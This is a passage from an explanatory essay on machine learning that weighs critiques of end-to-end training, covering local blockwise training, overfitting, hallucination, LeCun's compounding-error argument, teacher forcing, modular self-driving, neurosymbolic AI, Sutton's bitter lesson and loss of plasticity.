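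The higher loss in the language models is a form of underfitting. Both Moon's and Yin's models were trained on essentially one pass through their text, so they had little opportunity to overfit it, and their higher loss means that they learned less from the same data. Laskin and colleagues found the same tendency in a more direct test, in which an 18-layer residual network memorized random labels for CIFAR-10 images less well with local training than with backpropagation.

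Separate training worked better than end-to-end training for Glasmachers's stacked modules, but he knew the correct output of each module. A middle block in a language model has no known correct output, so its local loss is only a substitute for what the later layers need.

### Overfitting

On CIFAR-10 with its real labels, Laskin and colleagues found that local training made an 18-layer network overfit more, even though it makes networks worse at memorizing. The training loss was about the same however they divided the network, but the test results got worse as the blocks got smaller. On ImageNet, local training of a 50-layer network also compared better with end-to-end training on training accuracy than on validation accuracy. The researchers suspect that local training overfits more and would do better with more data.

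This is the opposite of what we would expect from Löwe and colleagues' criticism. It also differs from what Allen-Zhu and Li call overfitting in the lower layers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, the lower layers err by fitting a real part of the target that they can't represent properly, and more data would not fix that.

One result favors local training. On the 5,000 labeled images of STL-10, where overfitting is a serious risk, Wang and colleagues got a test error of 21.0% with InfoPro in two blocks and 22.3% with end-to-end training. The end-to-end result varied by about 1.6 points between runs, so the difference may be chance. The simple local loss did worse than end-to-end training, at 25.6%. A local loss that preserves information may therefore help a little when labels are scarce, but cutting the gradient doesn't by itself reduce overfitting.

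### Hallucination without end-to-end gradients

No published study appears to have measured how often a locally trained language model hallucinates. Moon and colleagues measured only the loss on held-out text. Yin and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy on tests that always require an answer, so their results don't show whether a model would output made-up facts or "I don't know."

The last block is still trained with the cross-entropy objective that Kalai and colleagues blame for the errors of base models, so there is little theoretical reason to expect local training to reduce hallucination. It could even make hallucination somewhat worse, since a model that learns less from the same text probably learns fewer facts. The worse results on LAMBADA suggest this, but completing a story is a poor test of factual knowledge.

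Training without end-to-end gradients is more promising in post-training. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) blocks the gradient at a single point in the middle of a pretrained model. The upper half learns the new task, while the lower half learns to reconstruct features. The paper reports equal or better performance on the task and better preservation of the model's earlier abilities. Fine-tuning on new facts can damage old knowledge and increase hallucination, so a method that protects the lower layers might reduce both.

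A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two versions of the same model on the same invented biographies, one end to end and one in four separate blocks. They could match the versions for loss and count each one's false answers about people who were and were not in the training data.

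## What do the wider critiques of end-to-end training claim, and what are the replies?

Some of the best-known critics of deep learning object to more than the four failures. They also criticize how models generate text, the lack of symbols inside networks, the disorder in what networks learn, and the amount of data networks need. They often direct these criticisms at end-to-end training, but most of the criticisms would apply equally to a network trained in separate blocks.

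### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who now chairs the company AMI Labs, argues that language models are doomed because they produce text one token at a time. Suppose each token has the same probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error at each token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time. In his slides for a September 2025 talk, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, LeCun states that the formula assumes independent errors and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

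The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three of them: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Recovery makes the largest difference. In the last column of the table, a model that has gone wrong is assumed to have a 10% chance of recovering at each token.

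| Tokens | 1% errors, no recovery | 0.01% errors, no recovery | 1% errors, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 91% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% | 91% |

With recovery, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text becomes. The 10% recovery rate is only an illustration. Miranda proposes fitting this kind of model to systems that work with a proof checker, but reports no results yet.

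Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and argue that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If only 90 of 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of error, the whole text is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. But if the share stays at 9%, the chance of getting the whole text right still falls exponentially with length, and is about 1 in 8,500 for 10,000 tokens. Their more optimistic conclusion requires the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They haven't fitted the model to data.

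The long tasks that models completed in 2026 are a better test. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The proof has 250,000 pages, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* At 400 tokens a page, that is 100 million tokens. If a model wrote them in one pass with an average of one unrecoverable error per million tokens, its chance of success would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. In OpenAI's October release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Their main objection is that people can't read and absorb so many dense proofs.

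The formula doesn't describe systems like these. But Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the proof checker Lean could reject faulty steps, so the proof doesn't show how well a model recovers without help. Errors sometimes persist, as some wrong references did in the HalluHard conversations.

A newer formal version of the argument, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. It suggests measuring a program's error by the number of tests it fails. That number can drop when a coding agent runs the tests and then edits its program, which violates the assumption.

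LeCun's recent statements emphasize output length less. In October 2026 he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). This differs from the objection about length, since programs and proofs are among the longest things models write.

Neither objection is about end-to-end training. A language model trained in four separate blocks would still generate one token at a time. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun wants world models, which predict the results of actions so that a system can plan. His preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of an image or video instead of every pixel. Researchers train JEPA networks, like language models, by gradient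 descent and backpropagation.

### Learning only from correct beginnings

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that training itself can prevent a language model from learning to predict the next token well. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. These correct tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns to plan. The compounding argument doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and goes wrong only when it has to build on its own output.

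Their test uses a graph in which several paths lead away from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. If the paths are 7→3→9 and 7→5→2 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2. During training, the model is shown the 5 before it has to predict the 2, so it can find the 2 by looking up the link that begins with 5. Only the first step, from 7 to 5, requires looking ahead to the goal.

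Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about the goal from the later tokens. It must learn the first step from that step's loss alone, by finding several operations that work only in combination. With ten candidate operations and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and, as with parity, a nearly correct one may score no better than a wrong one.

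The researchers trained Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, which gives 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the problem as too little gradient signal for the crucial early token. Depth isn't the cause. Two changes can fix the problem while keeping end-to-end gradients. The first is to write the path backwards, from goal to start, which makes every step a simple lookup. Even small models learned the task this way. The second is to hide the correct prefix during training. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models failed to fit even the training data.

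So this is a valid criticism of a training task that most language models share, but not of adjusting all layers together. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the task also harms story writing, where an author may need to know the ending before writing the opening, but they didn't test this.

### Driving with or without defined steps

A related complaint is that a network learns too little from a single final answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) apply this complaint to self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both have a commercial interest in the question as leaders of Mobileye, which sells driving systems.

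Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start with the data needed to check a system. If a system fails with probability ε on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. It therefore takes about three million trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million. They expect that training an end-to-end system would take several orders of magnitude more data than checking it.

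They propose dividing the task into meaningful parts. One module detects vehicles anywhere in the image, and a second reacts only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position. Suppose half of all images contain a vehicle, but only one in every 100,000 shows a vehicle dangerously close. A network that learns only when to brake gets one example of danger per 100,000 images, while the detector gets 50,000 examples of vehicles.

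The saving depends on the detector recognizing a truck directly ahead as reliably as it recognizes cars elsewhere. Someone also has to label the vehicles, as in the 2017 decomposition experiments. The modules can still be deep networks trained by backpropagation.

Recent theory supports the general point. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that repeats one operation to reach an answer. The number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the data include only the final answer, but it doesn't grow with the number of steps if the data include every step and the operation comes from a class of finite capacity. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can be computationally hard even when learning the individual step is easy.

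But these are worst cases, and the opposite can also happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a problem in which the possible rules differ in their first step but all give the same answer after the second. Predicting the answer takes no examples, while learning the first step can take many. These papers use "end-to-end" to mean learning from final answers only, regardless of the gradient's path.

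So far, self-driving systems built from separate components have a better record on the road than those trained end to end, though the comparison is poorly controlled. Waymo long used separate components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. Its researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers. In 2024, Tesla widely released software that uses a neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. When it started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car. But Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Tesla's don't, so the training method may explain little of the difference. According to LeCun, by October 2026 no one had built a level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere.

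The two approaches have also grown closer, and developers can use end-to-end gradients while keeping defined steps. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that passes gradients between its components during training but still produces explicit objects and road features, which other software can check.

### Symbols, facts and proof checkers

Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need explicit symbols. In his view, a network that stores only statistical associations has no separate record for each person or fact, so it mixes up their details and keeps inventing things. He wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with rules, programs and stored knowledge.

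Marcus now regards the industry's products as proof that he was right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to leaked source code from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. His other examples are AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, and any chatbot that runs code to work out an answer.

By this definition, almost any useful software built around a network is neurosymbolic, since nearly all programs contain if-then rules. How much the symbolic part contributes matters more. Removing it and measuring how far performance falls would help to settle this, but companies rarely publish enough detail. *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for not revealing whether its model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it, or revised its attempts repeatedly.

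In his latest statement, on 22 November 2026, Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will carry over to fields such as medicine or business. The proof relied on an expert, on Lean, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. Few other fields have anything comparable. He adds that current AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many applications.

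LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have argued against Marcus that networks can learn to manipulate symbols without built-in rules. Marcus replies in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that a system that learns to use symbols is still a hybrid. That makes his position easier to defend but concedes much of the original dispute, because if a network can learn to use symbols from examples, end-to-end training can produce at least part of what he says is missing.

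The mathematical results support each side on a different point. The networks helped to find new proofs, which is hard to explain if they only recombine familiar phrases. But they needed a checker that rejects every invalid step to guarantee that the proofs were valid. Outside mathematics, the guarantee is weaker. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that reliability also depends on which tool a model chooses and how it combines the results, and that models often get both wrong. For example, a model can get the right number from a calculator and still put it in the wrong formula.

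Marcus's prediction about hallucination is only partly right. Leading models now almost never invent references, and rewarding abstention can reduce wrong answers without a database. But the statistical account of hallucination supports him on rare facts, where an external store can supply what the model would otherwise guess.

His criticism does concern end-to-end training in one sense, because a system that contains Lean isn't differentiable end to end. Lean's answer is only yes or no, so no gradient can pass through it. Developers get around this by treating the answer as a reward, whose gradient still runs through the whole network.

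### The bitter lesson

The main general defense of learning over hand-built structure comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually perform best. He says that building human knowledge into a system helps at first and pleases its designers, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with more computation overtakes it.

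His examples start with chess, where programs that relied on deep search and had little built-in knowledge of the game beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of it. Go followed 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. Speech recognition moved from rules about words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep networks, and computer vision abandoned hand-designed edge detectors.

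This history is a reason not to read too much into small experiments. The pipelines that turned database facts into sentences invented far less than the end-to-end systems of 2019, but Sutton would expect hand-built steps to help in the short term. Any advantage they have in driving may turn out to be short-term too.

But the essay defends search and learning, not specifically end-to-end training. The chess program Deep Blue had no network trained by backpropagation, and a network trained in blocks also learns from data and can use more computing power. The lesson is also hard to test, because Sutton gives no date by which the general method should win. He also accepts some built-in structure, such as convolution. Lean partly fits his argument, since it lets a model search for proofs on a large scale, but it also partly fits Marcus's, since people wrote its library, mathlib, by hand.

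### Right outputs from tangled networks

A network may also give the right answers while representing concepts badly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training towards a specific objective, usually by backpropagation and gradient descent, tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means that the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled means that behaviors that should be independent affect one another.

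For example, a network that draws a face could use one function for both eyes, so that changing a single weight makes both larger. Another network could draw the same face with two unrelated functions, one of which also affects the mouth. Changing a weight would reveal this difference, even though no test of the finished picture could. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same distinction in causal terms, stating that two networks can match on every observation and still respond differently to an intervention.

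Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning each point's coordinates into a color. Kumar and colleagues took a few of these evolved networks, including one that draws a skull, and trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

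The comparison shows that two networks with nearly the same output can have very different internal organization, but it is weak evidence that gradient descent causes the difference. The evolved networks also started small and grew, people chose which ones survived, and nobody set out to produce a skull. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who also co-wrote the newer paper, found that evolution usually failed when they set a particular Picbreeder image as its target. The fixed objective may therefore matter more than the gradient, and local learning also has fixed objectives.

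Reusable concepts are also of little use to a network that learns a single picture, but they may help a language model predict trillions of varied tokens. Language models contain some shared concepts, such as Gemma 2's features for familiar names. But fine-tuning PaLM 2 on new facts of one kind could make it worse at answering questions of another kind, which suggests that its representations are partly entangled. Nobody has shown that a network with less entangled representations would hallucinate less.

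### Networks that stop learning

One of the strongest criticisms of gradient descent comes from Sutton's own group. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, if training continues through a long series of tasks. In one experiment, a network learned 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet photographs apart. Its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% on the last, about what a linear network achieves.

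A network that has lost plasticity does badly on a new task that a fresh network of the same design would learn well. This is a form of underfitting that develops over time. It differs from forgetting old facts, which is what happened in Zucchet and colleagues' small model.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the end-to-end gradient but also resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random starting weights during training. This preserved plasticity for as long as the experiments ran. The researchers conclude that continual learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent. This need is a real limit of the standard method, but the result doesn't suggest that cutting the gradient between layers would remove it.

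Developers of language models mostly avoid loss of plasticity by mixing their data and running training in a few long stages, or by starting again with a new model. The problem would matter more for a system that had to keep learning for years from whatever data arrived.
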